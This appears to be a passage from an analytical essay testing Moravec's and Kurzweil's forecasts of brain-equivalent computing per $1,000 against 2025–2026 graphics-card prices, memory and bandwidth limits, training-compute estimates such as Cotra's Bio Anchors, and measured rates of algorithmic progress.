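The 8-bit speed also depends on how precisely the chip adds up the many products in a matrix multiplication. The card reaches 246.9 trillion operations per second if it keeps the running total of 8-bit floating-point products in 16 bits, but only half that if it uses 32 bits. At half speed, it offers 1.5 × 10^14 operations per second for $1,000, slightly less than the average AI chip.

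Moravec's unit needs a further adjustment because he counted instructions. The RTX 5070 has 6,144 ordinary arithmetic units that run at up to 2.512 billion cycles a second:

6,144 × 2.512 × 10^9 = 1.5 × 10^13 instructions per second

Because NVIDIA counts a multiplication and the addition that follows it as two operations, although the chip does both in one instruction, NVIDIA's 32-bit figure is twice the instruction rate. The ordinary circuits therefore provide about 1.9 × 10^13 instructions per second for $1,000. That is enough for Moravec's 1988 brain figure, which he expected $1,000 to buy by 2030, but is only a fifth of his 1998 figure.

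So whether Moravec's later forecast has already come true depends on whether the matrix units count. He wanted a general-purpose computer, which suggests leaving them out. But they are good at the kind of image processing he based his estimate on, which applies the same simple calculation to every part of a picture.

### Whole computers, rent and electricity

A graphics card needs a computer to run it. The best Black Friday price for a desktop with an RTX 5070 Ti was $2,800, according to GamesRadar+'s *The best Black Friday deal on an RTX 5070 Ti rig*. Dividing the card's speed by the price of the whole machine gives 1.3 × 10^14 8-bit operations per second for $1,000, less than half the result for the card alone. This is still slightly above Moravec's estimate of 10^14 for the brain, but only about one-eightieth of Kurzweil's 10^16.

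Both men had a complete personal computer in mind, so this is the fairer comparison. The card's price is the better measure for someone who already owns a suitable computer. Epoch AI's figures also cover only the chip and its circuit board, not the server around them.

At the $1.20 an hour that TweakTown gave for renting Google's TPU v5e, $1,000 pays for about 35 days of one chip, which does 393 trillion 8-bit operations per second. The same money could instead rent 25 of these chips for about 33 hours. Together they do roughly 10^16 operations per second, which matches Kurzweil's estimate for the brain.

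The 25 chips cost about $30 an hour, which is close to what many people in rich countries earn. Hardware at 10^16 operations per second is therefore borderline by Moravec's economic test, which is that a humanlike machine should cost less than a person. But $1,000 spread over three years of continuous use is less than 4 cents an hour, so the $1,000 test is about 800 times stricter.

Electricity can cost as much as the card. The RTX 5070 uses up to 250 watts, about twelve times as much as a brain. Running it at full power for three years takes 6,570 kilowatt-hours, which would cost $985 at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. Price-performance figures such as Our World in Data's leave out the cost of electricity.

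### Kurzweil's factor of 100

Kurzweil's forecast assumes that neural-network calculations cost at most a hundredth as much as conventional ones. He expected this saving particularly from chips that do the arithmetic with digitally controlled analogue electronics. At a hundredth of the price, 10^16 neural-network calculations per second cost as much as 10^14 conventional ones, which is the figure in Moravec's forecast.

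Even with the full discount, $1,000 of hardware falls somewhat short of Kurzweil's forecast. The ordinary 32-bit circuits of the RTX 5070 provide 3.9 × 10^13 operations per second for $1,000. Multiplying by 100 gives 3.9 × 10^15. Kurzweil's 2005 brain figure is 2.6 times that, and his 2001 figure is 5 times that. He expected $1,000 to buy both amounts by 2023.

Cards on sale in 2026 don't deliver the full discount either. The RTX 5070's matrix units are 8 times as fast with 8-bit numbers as its ordinary circuits are with 32-bit ones, or 32 times as fast with 4-bit numbers and sparsity. For the H100, which has more powerful matrix units, the ratio is almost 60 with 8-bit numbers and sparsity. These chips are digital, so their speeds don't show what Kurzweil's analogue circuits might have achieved.

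Moravec wrote in 1998 that a general-purpose machine may use ten times the resources of a machine specialised for one task, a smaller gap than Kurzweil estimated. The card's factor of 8, without sparsity, is closer to Moravec's estimate.

The 8-bit results in the shortfall table already include this gain from specialised circuits, so multiplying them by 100 would count much of it twice.

By Kurzweil's formula, a hundredfold increase in computation per dollar takes nearly eight years starting from 2000, not the six he gave. The time doesn't fall to about six years until the 2020s.

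### Memory

To match a brain, a machine needs memory as well as speed. Moravec rated each machine and animal in his chart by the speed and memory of the smallest general-purpose computer that could imitate it. He estimated the human brain's memory at 10^14 bytes, or one byte per synapse.

The RTX 5070 has 12 gigabytes of memory, so at that card's price $1,000 buys about 15 gigabytes, 6,700 times less than Moravec's figure. With AI Impacts' count of 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses, at one byte per synapse, the shortfall is between 12,000 and 21,000 times. A $1,000 card is therefore much further from Moravec's estimate of the brain's memory than from Kurzweil's estimate of its speed.

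Even at a quarter of a bit per synapse, the lowest estimate that Carlsmith reports, 10^14 synapses would need about 3 trillion bytes of memory, 200 times what a $1,000 graphics card has.

An emulation would need more than one byte per synapse, because it must also store which neurons each synapse connects. Identifying one neuron among 86 billion takes 37 bits, or almost 5 bytes. The emulation could save some of this space if much of the brain's wiring follows simple rules, such as neurons connecting mostly to their neighbours.

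Shorter numbers save memory as well as time. According to NVIDIA, the image generator FLUX.1 [dev] needs more than 23 gigabytes with 16-bit numbers but less than 10 with 4-bit ones, so it fits on a 16-gigabyte card only in the shorter format.

A functional simulation might need far less memory than estimates based on synapse count. Image-recognition networks often apply one small set of stored numbers to every part of a picture, whereas the retina needs separate cells and synapses for each part. Nobody knows how much of the brain a program could compress in this way.

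Moravec checked his brain estimate using a ratio of one megabyte of memory per MIPS. Graphics cards have far less memory for their speed. The RTX 5070 has one megabyte for every 1,300 MIPS, even without counting its matrix units. Ordinary computer memory and disks cost less per byte, but a processor takes much longer to read them.

Storing one byte per synapse, or 10^14 bytes, in graphics memory would take about 8,300 of these cards, costing $6.7 million. Together they would do 2 × 10^18 8-bit operations per second, 200 times Kurzweil's estimate of what functional simulation requires.

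### Reading the memory fast enough

To use a synapse's strength in a calculation, the processor has to read it from memory. Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes it can read per second. The RTX 5070's bandwidth is 672 gigabytes a second, which scales to 840 gigabytes a second for $1,000. The table shows how much bandwidth a program would need for 10^14 synapses of one byte each.

| How often the program reads each synapse | Bytes per second | Shortfall for $1,000 |
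|---|---|---|
| Once every ten seconds | 10^13 | 12 times |
| Once a second | 10^14 | 120 times |
| 200 times a second | 2 × 10^16 | 24,000 times |
| Once every millisecond | 10^17 | 120,000 times |

The top two rows use Carlsmith's firing rates, the third uses Kurzweil's, and the last uses the fixed time steps of many brain simulations. The choice changes the shortfall by a factor of up to 10,000.

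Bandwidth also explains much of the difference between a chip's peak speed and the speed it reaches in practice. To reach its peak 8-bit speed, the RTX 5070 has to do about 367 operations for every byte it reads:

246.9 × 10^12 operations per second / 672 × 10^9 bytes per second = 367 operations per byte

A neural network that handles one input at a time does only two operations with each stored number, a multiplication and an addition. If each number takes one byte and the chip must read it from main memory, the card does about 1.3 × 10^12 operations per second, or half a per cent of its peak. That works out to 1.7 × 10^12 operations per second per $1,000, which is below every brain figure in the shortfall table.

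AI companies get around this by processing many users' requests together, so the chip reads each number once and uses it for all of them. This can bring a chip much closer to its peak speed, but it resembles running many copies of a brain at once, and the forecast was about a single brain.

Epoch AI likewise warns that its figures are peak speeds, and that the actual speed depends on the software, task, memory and links between chips. A program can run at much more than half a per cent of peak speed if it reuses each number many times, as image recognition often does, but not if it uses each synapse only once per spike.

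Bandwidth matters less, however, if a machine has enough memory. Each RTX 5070 in the $6.7 million machine could read its entire memory 56 times a second. That is more than enough for synapses that receive one or two spikes a second, but only about a quarter of what Kurzweil's 200 events a second would require. The 8,300 cards would also have to send spikes to one another, and consumer cards lack the fast links that connect data-centre chips.

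### How many years an error costs

Kurzweil defends his date by arguing that errors in the brain estimate hardly move it. The next table tests this by converting those errors into years at three rates of progress: his own formula, starting from 10^16 in 2023; the sixteen-month doubling time from his 2024 book; and a doubling time of 2.2 years, near the middle of Epoch AI's estimates.

| Brain figure too low by a factor of | Doublings needed | Delay on Kurzweil's formula | Delay at 16 months per doubling | Delay at 2.2 years per doubling |
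|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 | 3 years | 4 years | 7 years |
| 100 | 6.6 | 6 years | 9 years | 15 years |
| 1,000 | 10 | 9 years | 13 years | 22 years |
| 10,000 | 13.3 | 11 years | 18 years | 29 years |

Kurzweil was right by his own curve. But the high end of Carlsmith's range is 10,000 times the low end, and at a doubling time of 2.2 years, computation per dollar would take almost three decades to grow that much.

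His defence also omits the doubling time, to which the date is more sensitive. In 2000 the formula gave 2.5 × 10^9 calculations per second for $1,000. To reach 2 × 10^16, price-performance had to grow 8-million-fold, or double 23 times. Each month added to the average doubling time delays the date by 23 months. Six extra months delay it by more than eleven years, as much as a 10,000-fold error in the brain estimate would on Kurzweil's curve.

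A lower estimate for the brain brings the date forward. The $270 AMD card of 2023 provided about 8 × 10^13 operations per second per $1,000. If Moravec's 10^14 is the right figure for the brain, Kurzweil's date was almost exactly right, because his brain figure and his forecast of the computation $1,000 would buy were both about 100 times too high.

For each brain estimate that $1,000 falls short of in 2026, the same arithmetic gives a date when $1,000 would buy enough computing power to match it. The next table starts from the RTX 5070's peak 8-bit speed at its November price.

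| Brain figure (per second) | Date at 16 months per doubling | Date at 2.2 years per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 2029 | 2031 |
| 10^16 | 2034 | 2038 |
| 10^17 | 2038 | 2045 |
| 10^19 | 2047 | 2060 |

These dates take only arithmetic speed into account. If memory per dollar also doubled every 2.2 years, $1,000 would buy 10^14 bytes of graphics memory in about 2055. Recent progress has been slower. Between the RTX 3070 of 2020 and the RTX 5070 of 2025, memory, bandwidth and peak 8-bit speed each rose by only about half. But this is a single line of gaming cards, and Nvidia decides how much memory to put on them for commercial as well as technical reasons.

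The dates also assume steady growth from a year in which card prices rose sharply. The RTX 5070 Ti's increase from $749 to $1,199 cancelled out about eleven months of progress if computation per dollar doubles every sixteen months, or a year and a half if it doubles every 2.2 years. If prices return to their old level, that progress will be restored.

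## Whether brain-scale hardware leads to human-level AI

Kurzweil used his prediction that $1,000 would buy the computing power of a brain to forecast machines with human abilities. He expected human-level AI in 2029, six years after the later of his dates for the hardware. Moravec tied AI more closely to hardware, because he thought the performance of AI programs follows the hardware that researchers can afford.

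Moravec's main evidence came from thirty years of computer vision. A program could track a white line at 1 MIPS, a complicated grey patch at 10 MIPS, and a road at 100 MIPS. Similarly, programs that read printed text relied at 10 MIPS on descriptions of letter shapes written by programmers, but past 100 MIPS they could learn unusual typefaces from examples.

Hans Moravec compared computing power to water rising over a landscape of human abilities. Arithmetic and rote memory are the lowlands, chess and theorem proving are the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction are the peaks. In 1998 he expected the water to cover the peaks within half a century.

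Spelled out, the inference from hardware to intelligence runs as follows:

1. By a certain date, $1,000 buys as many calculations per second as a brain does.
2. With the right software, a machine that fast could do whatever a brain does.
3. Somebody will have that software by about the same date.
4. Human-level AI will therefore arrive at about that date.

The price record and the brain estimates are relevant only to the claim about calculations per second. If the brain estimate is right, it is hard to deny that suitable software could exist. The weak point is the assumption that somebody will have the software in time, which neither man had a chart to support.

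Kurzweil did say where the software might come from. His "most compelling scenario" in the 2001 essay was to scan a brain and copy its design, at first from thin slices of a frozen brain and by about 2030 with tiny robots in the blood vessels. He also suggested training large neural networks to read. He expected computers to read and understand documents on their own in the 2010s, and then to read all the world's literature. The developers of today's language models took a route much closer to this than to brain scanning.

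One of Moravec's examples counts against the inference from brain-scale hardware to human-level AI. In 1996 a program called EQP proved an algebra conjecture that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. It ran for five weeks at 50 MIPS, or about 1.5 × 10^14 instructions. By Moravec's estimate, a brain does that much computing in a second and a half. The amount of computation a machine needs for a task can evidently be very different from the amount a brain uses.

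Supercomputers provide a rough test of the assumption that the software will follow once hardware is fast enough. By 2014 Sequoia was doing 1.7 × 10^16 FLOP/s, more than Kurzweil's figure for functional simulation, but nobody had a humanlike program to run on it. The test isn't fair to Moravec, who had predicted that the owners of such machines would use them for physics.

### Allen and Greaves on understanding the brain

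In "The Singularity Isn't Near" (MIT Technology Review, October 2011), Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves challenged the assumption about software. They were disputing Kurzweil's date of 2045 for the Singularity, so their argument applies even more strongly to his earlier date of 2029.

According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, developers could get the software by understanding the brain in detail, by duplicating a brain, or by building something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought none of these would happen by 2045. They wrote that understanding the brain's structure "is getting harder as we learn more" (quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress*, 2011). They called this the complexity brake, which is much the same idea as the falling research productivity that Bloom and colleagues measured in chips.

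Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* quotes an analogy with birds to explain why duplicating a brain would still require understanding how it works. A complete diagram of a bird's anatomy isn't enough to simulate its flight, because we also need to know how the parts work together. The failure to simulate the roundworm *C. elegans* from its wiring diagram supports this argument.

In *Kurzweil Responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen had apparently not read the 2005 book and cited only the 2001 essay. His main argument was that the brain can't be as complicated as Allen and Greaves claimed, because its design has to fit into the genome. He estimated that the part of the genome that describes the brain compresses to about 25 million bytes, which is smaller than many computer programs.

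Moravec made a similar point in 1998. Identifying one of the brain's 100 billion neurons takes 37 bits, so listing the target of each of its 10^14 synapses would take about 4 × 10^15 bits, roughly a million times the few billion bits the human genome holds. Most of the wiring must therefore follow general rules or come from learning.

This is a good answer to the claim that every circuit in the brain has its own separate design, but a weaker answer to the complexity brake. A short description can be very hard to work out from the thing it describes, and a brain develops from the genome only with living cells and years of experience.

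Kurzweil also denied that software improves slowly. He cited a planning problem that better algorithms alone made 43,000 times faster to solve between 1988 and 2003, or about one doubling a year. Faster processors contributed a speedup of only about 1,000 times. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, later cited *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* by Hernandez and Brown (2020) for a similar rate of algorithmic improvement on related problems between 1996 and 2017. But researchers already knew how to state those problems and check the answers, and speeding up a known method differs from finding a method for something no program can do.

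Allen and Greaves have so far been right about neuroscience. But their forecast required all three routes to stay closed, and developers have since made great progress on building from scratch. Allen and Greaves had dismissed the AI programs of their day as brittle and unable to generalise. They didn't foresee that developers could train a network to write, program and do mathematics without understanding in detail how either the brain or the network does it.

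### Yudkowsky on comparing brains with machines

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, thinks the brain estimate is the wrong number to start from. He argues this in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) through an imaginary dialogue with Moravec and later forecasters. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI with the broad abilities of a person.

On his account, when AGI arrives depends on how much computing power people have, how much they know about building AI, and how much computing power AGI requires at each level of knowledge. Only the first has a reliable chart. As knowledge grows, AGI requires less computing power, and it becomes possible once people have as much as it requires.

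A hypothetical example shows how much the rate of software progress matters. Suppose $1,000 buys a machine a million times too slow to run human-level AI, even with the best software anyone knows how to write. If computation per dollar doubles every two years and the software never improves, $1,000 will buy a fast enough machine in 40 years. If better software also halves the computation needed every eight months, it will take 10 years.

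Yudkowsky's best-known argument compares computation to energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast AGI for the year when engineers could supply 20 watts to a computer, because brains and chips use energy too differently. He argues that they use computation just as differently, and that comparing their computing power seems reasonable only because we know so little about how a brain computes.

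He does think the brain figure overstates how much computation human-level AI needs. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so anything a brain does in half a second can take at most about 100 sequential steps. The brain makes up for this by doing an enormous number of things at once. A chip can imitate parallel work by doing the pieces in turn very fast, but slow parallel parts can't in general imitate a long sequence of steps. Some tasks should therefore take a chip far fewer operations than they take a brain.

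A fair reply to the energy argument is that AI systems improve fairly regularly when developers give them more computation, and that they began to match people at vision and speech as their computing power came within a few powers of ten of the brain's. Energy use has no similar relationship to performance, except where more watts mean more computation. The brain's computing power could therefore be a useful clue to what human-level AI takes, even if it is not a requirement.

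Another reply, similar to one Cotra made, is that brain estimates can put a limit on how late AGI will arrive, even if they can't be used to predict exactly when. By the time developers can afford one workable way to build AGI, somebody may well have built it that way or found a cheaper one.

Yudkowsky answered that the limit holds only if the expensive route would work, and he doubted that it would. He suspected that a scaled-up version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would level off at about the performance expected of GPT-4. That guess has held up poorly. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 blog post, finds that the relation between computation and performance has mostly held and that no new paradigm has replaced the old one. The post still credits Yudkowsky with a related prediction, that AGI would arrive before the 2050s because either existing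 methods would succeed early or people would find better ones. So far, the existing methods are succeeding early.

Yudkowsky also recalls asking Kurzweil in person, in about 2004, why Moore's law should continue at the same pace for decades after machines reached human intelligence, when those machines could think thousands of times faster and design new chips themselves. Kurzweil replied that AI's faster research would keep the trend going. Yudkowsky thought this treated the graph as the cause of progress in chips. That progress has come from human researchers, and the trend needn't continue unchanged once something else does the research.

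### Training a mind and running one

All the brain estimates describe the cost of running an existing mind, which is separate from the cost of creating one. Developers create a neural network by training it, which means adjusting its parameters (the stored numbers that determine its output) using a huge number of examples. After that, anyone with a copy can run it.

Kurzweil and Moravec both distinguished between training a system and running it. Kurzweil pointed out that his colleagues had spent years teaching one computer to recognise speech, but a customer could copy the result in seconds. Moravec imagined factory computers a thousand times as powerful as the ones in robots.

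The simplest estimate of the training cost treats a person's upbringing as the training run. Take 10^15 FLOP/s, Carlsmith's central figure for the brain, and about 10^9 seconds, or 32 years:

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 operations

GPT-3 took about 10^23 operations to train, a tenth of the 10^24 estimated for a brain over a lifetime. Epoch AI estimated that the largest training run as of September 2025 used about 5 × 10^26, or 500 times the lifetime figure. Even at 10^17 FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's range for the brain, a lifetime comes to 10^26 operations, a fifth of what that run used. The lifetime figure exceeds the 2025 run only with a higher estimate, such as Kurzweil's 10^19 FLOP/s for detailed simulation, which gives 10^28 operations.

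If a lifetime's computation were enough to produce a human mind, the 2025 run should have produced one, since it used far more. Either the brain figure is much too low, or present methods learn less from each operation than a child does. The second explanation is easy to believe because a child starts with a brain that evolution has already shaped, and the lifetime figure leaves out the computation that evolution required.

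The distinction greatly affects what $1,000 can do. At late-2026 prices, $1,000 worth of RTX 5070 hardware running at peak 8-bit speed would take about a century to perform 10^24 operations and about 51,000 years to perform 5 × 10^26. Moravec's factory computer, at 10^17 instructions per second, would need about 160 years for the larger run. He was right to separate training from use, but his factor of a thousand between them was far too small.

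### Cotra's training requirements

In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, usually called Bio Anchors, Cotra used estimates of the brain's computing power to estimate when developers could afford to train "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.

The lifetime calculation was only one of her starting points, or anchors. At the other extreme, she added up the computing done by the nervous systems of all animals throughout evolution, which comes to more than 10^40 operations. In between, she assumed that developers would train a network about as powerful as a brain, and estimated the cost like this:

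training operations = operations per second × length of each example in seconds × number of examples

The length of an example is how long the network has to act before it gets feedback on its performance. Predicting the next word takes a moment, but managing a project might take weeks, so each example would require weeks of running time.

Yudkowsky quotes two figures from the report, 10^16 operations per second and 10^13 examples. The table applies the formula to these figures. It leaves out the arithmetic for adjusting the parameters, and including it would roughly triple each result.

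| Length of each example | Training operations | Multiple of the largest run known in September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 10^29 | 200 |
| 1 hour | 4 × 10^32 | 700,000 |
| 1 week | 6 × 10^34 | 120 million |
| 1 year | 3 × 10^36 | 6 billion |

Cotra weighted the anchors and combined them. She then projected how fast chips would get cheaper, how much companies would spend, and how quickly better algorithms would reduce the computation needed. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, the result was a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100.

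By 2026 Cotra's middle date looked too late to many forecasters, and she had already moved it to 2040 in 2022. Astral Codex Ten attributes most of the error to her estimate of algorithmic progress. Cotra's main source was Hernandez and Brown's study, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 image-recognition network halved about every 16 months. She suspected that progress on transformative AI would be slower and assumed a halving every two to three years. She said she had spent less time on this than on any other part of the model.

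Later data from Epoch AI put the improvement at about threefold a year, a halving every seven or eight months. Developers' physical computing power for training grew 3.6-fold a year. Together, these rates multiply effective computation by about 10.7 a year, compared with the 3.6 implied by Cotra's assumptions. Effective computation would take almost 22 years to grow by twelve powers of ten at her rate, and under 12 years at the measured rate. John Crox put the measured rates into Tom Davidson's later version of her model and got a date of 2030 for AGI.

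Astral Codex Ten considers the method a success because correcting one or two inputs gives a forecast that now seems reasonable. This may be too generous, because AGI had not arrived when the post appeared, so "reasonable" means only that the corrected date agrees with what other forecasters currently believe. The anchors remain untested, and Astral Codex Ten admits that their average may be sensible only by luck.

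Some evidence suggests that the larger requirements in the table were too high. After five years of threefold annual improvement, the 5 × 10^26 operations of 2025 are equivalent to about 10^29 with the methods of 2020, which is the requirement for one-second examples. Systems trained on roughly this scale can already do tasks that take people hours. A network can apparently learn from many short predictions and then carry out a long task, so the computation needed for training doesn't have to grow in proportion to the length of the task.

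### What current systems can do and what they cost to run

The research organisation METR measures an AI system's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do the tasks that the system completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put GPT-4, from 2023, at about three and a half minutes. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, the limit of what its tasks can reliably measure. Those tasks are mostly programming and similar computer work. They don't test locomotion or hand-eye coordination, which Moravec placed among the last human abilities that machines would match, and completing a task half the time is well short of what an employer expects from a person.

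It is possible to estimate the computing power such systems use when they run, at least for models whose developers publish the details. The Chinese company DeepSeek's R1, a model from January 2025, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. At 50 tokens a second, much faster than anyone speaks, that comes to:

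37 × 10^9 parameters × 2 operations × 50 tokens per second = 3.7 × 10^12 operations per second

This is less than half the bottom of Carlsmith's range for the brain. The leading American companies don't publish the size of their models, but a model that used a trillion parameters for each token and produced 100 tokens a second would need 2 × 10^14 operations per second. That is twice Moravec's 1998 figure and a fifth of Carlsmith's central estimate.

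Some systems do difficult intellectual work with no more arithmetic per second than the lower estimates for the brain. This fits Yudkowsky's view that a machine could match a mind with fewer operations than the brain uses, but it doesn't prove it. These systems still lack some human abilities, and nobody knows how much computation adding them would take. A system may also use more computation by writing thousands of tokens of reasoning for one answer or making many attempts at once.

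Memory, rather than speed, prevents R1 from running on a $1,000 machine. At one byte per parameter, R1 takes up 671 gigabytes, about 45 times the graphics memory that $1,000 buys.

### Cheaper chips, bigger budgets and better algorithms

If AI progress depended only on hardware, AI would improve at the rate at which computation gets cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) measured the price of a given level of performance, which is closer to what users care about than the price of computation. It combined the prices that companies charged between April 2024 and November 2025 with results from tests of graduate-level science, competition mathematics and programming.

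For each test, they fitted an equation that relates the price of running it to the score and the date. The coefficient on the date shows how fast the price falls for a given score. They used only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price. Among these, the price of a given score fell by a factor of five to ten a year, halving every four to five months. In Kurzweil's formula, calculations per dollar double about every eleven months over the same period. The price of a given score therefore fell faster than even his accelerating curve implies for the price of computation.

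The result covers only nineteen months, and the estimate for programming depends on 21 prices. When Gundlach and colleagues included every model, prices fell only a little over half as fast. The rate also varied with difficulty. In science, the price of achieving the highest scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of achieving the lowest fell only 1.7-fold.

Some of the decline came from competition between companies. To remove that effect, Gundlach and colleagues looked at models that anyone may download and run, whose prices leave little room for profit. After they also allowed for cheaper hardware, the remaining decline was about a factor of three a year, which they attribute to better algorithms. Epoch AI's figure for training is also about three. The two estimates aren't fully independent, because Gundlach and colleagues took their test results and hardware trend from Epoch AI.

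Meanwhile, the cost of running the leading models on these tests rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, because the models were larger and wrote out more reasoning. On the science questions, about half of the progress came with higher spending per test. In an extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model on a set of visual puzzles. Moravec's economic condition, that a machine should cost less than a person, can therefore fail when an ability is new and hold for the same ability a year or two later.

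For training, the growth figures can be used to estimate roughly how much each factor contributed. Computation per dollar grew by a factor of 1.4 to 1.5 a year, according to Epoch AI's data on chips used for AI. Dividing the 3.6-fold growth in physical computation by that factor gives the part due to bigger budgets and longer training runs. The last column gives each factor's share of the total on a logarithmic scale.

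| Source of growth in effective training computation | Factor per year | Share of the growth |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper computation | 1.4 to 1.5 | 14 to 17 per cent |
| Greater spending and longer runs | 2.4 to 2.6 | 37 to 40 per cent |
| Better algorithms | 3.0 | 46 per cent |

The trend behind the $1,000 forecast thus accounts for about a sixth of the growth. Its indirect effect is probably larger, since cheaper chips let researchers run more experiments to test new algorithms. Companies might also have spent less if each dollar had bought less computation. But a forecaster in 2001 who knew the future price of computation exactly would still have had to guess how much companies would spend and how fast algorithms would improve.
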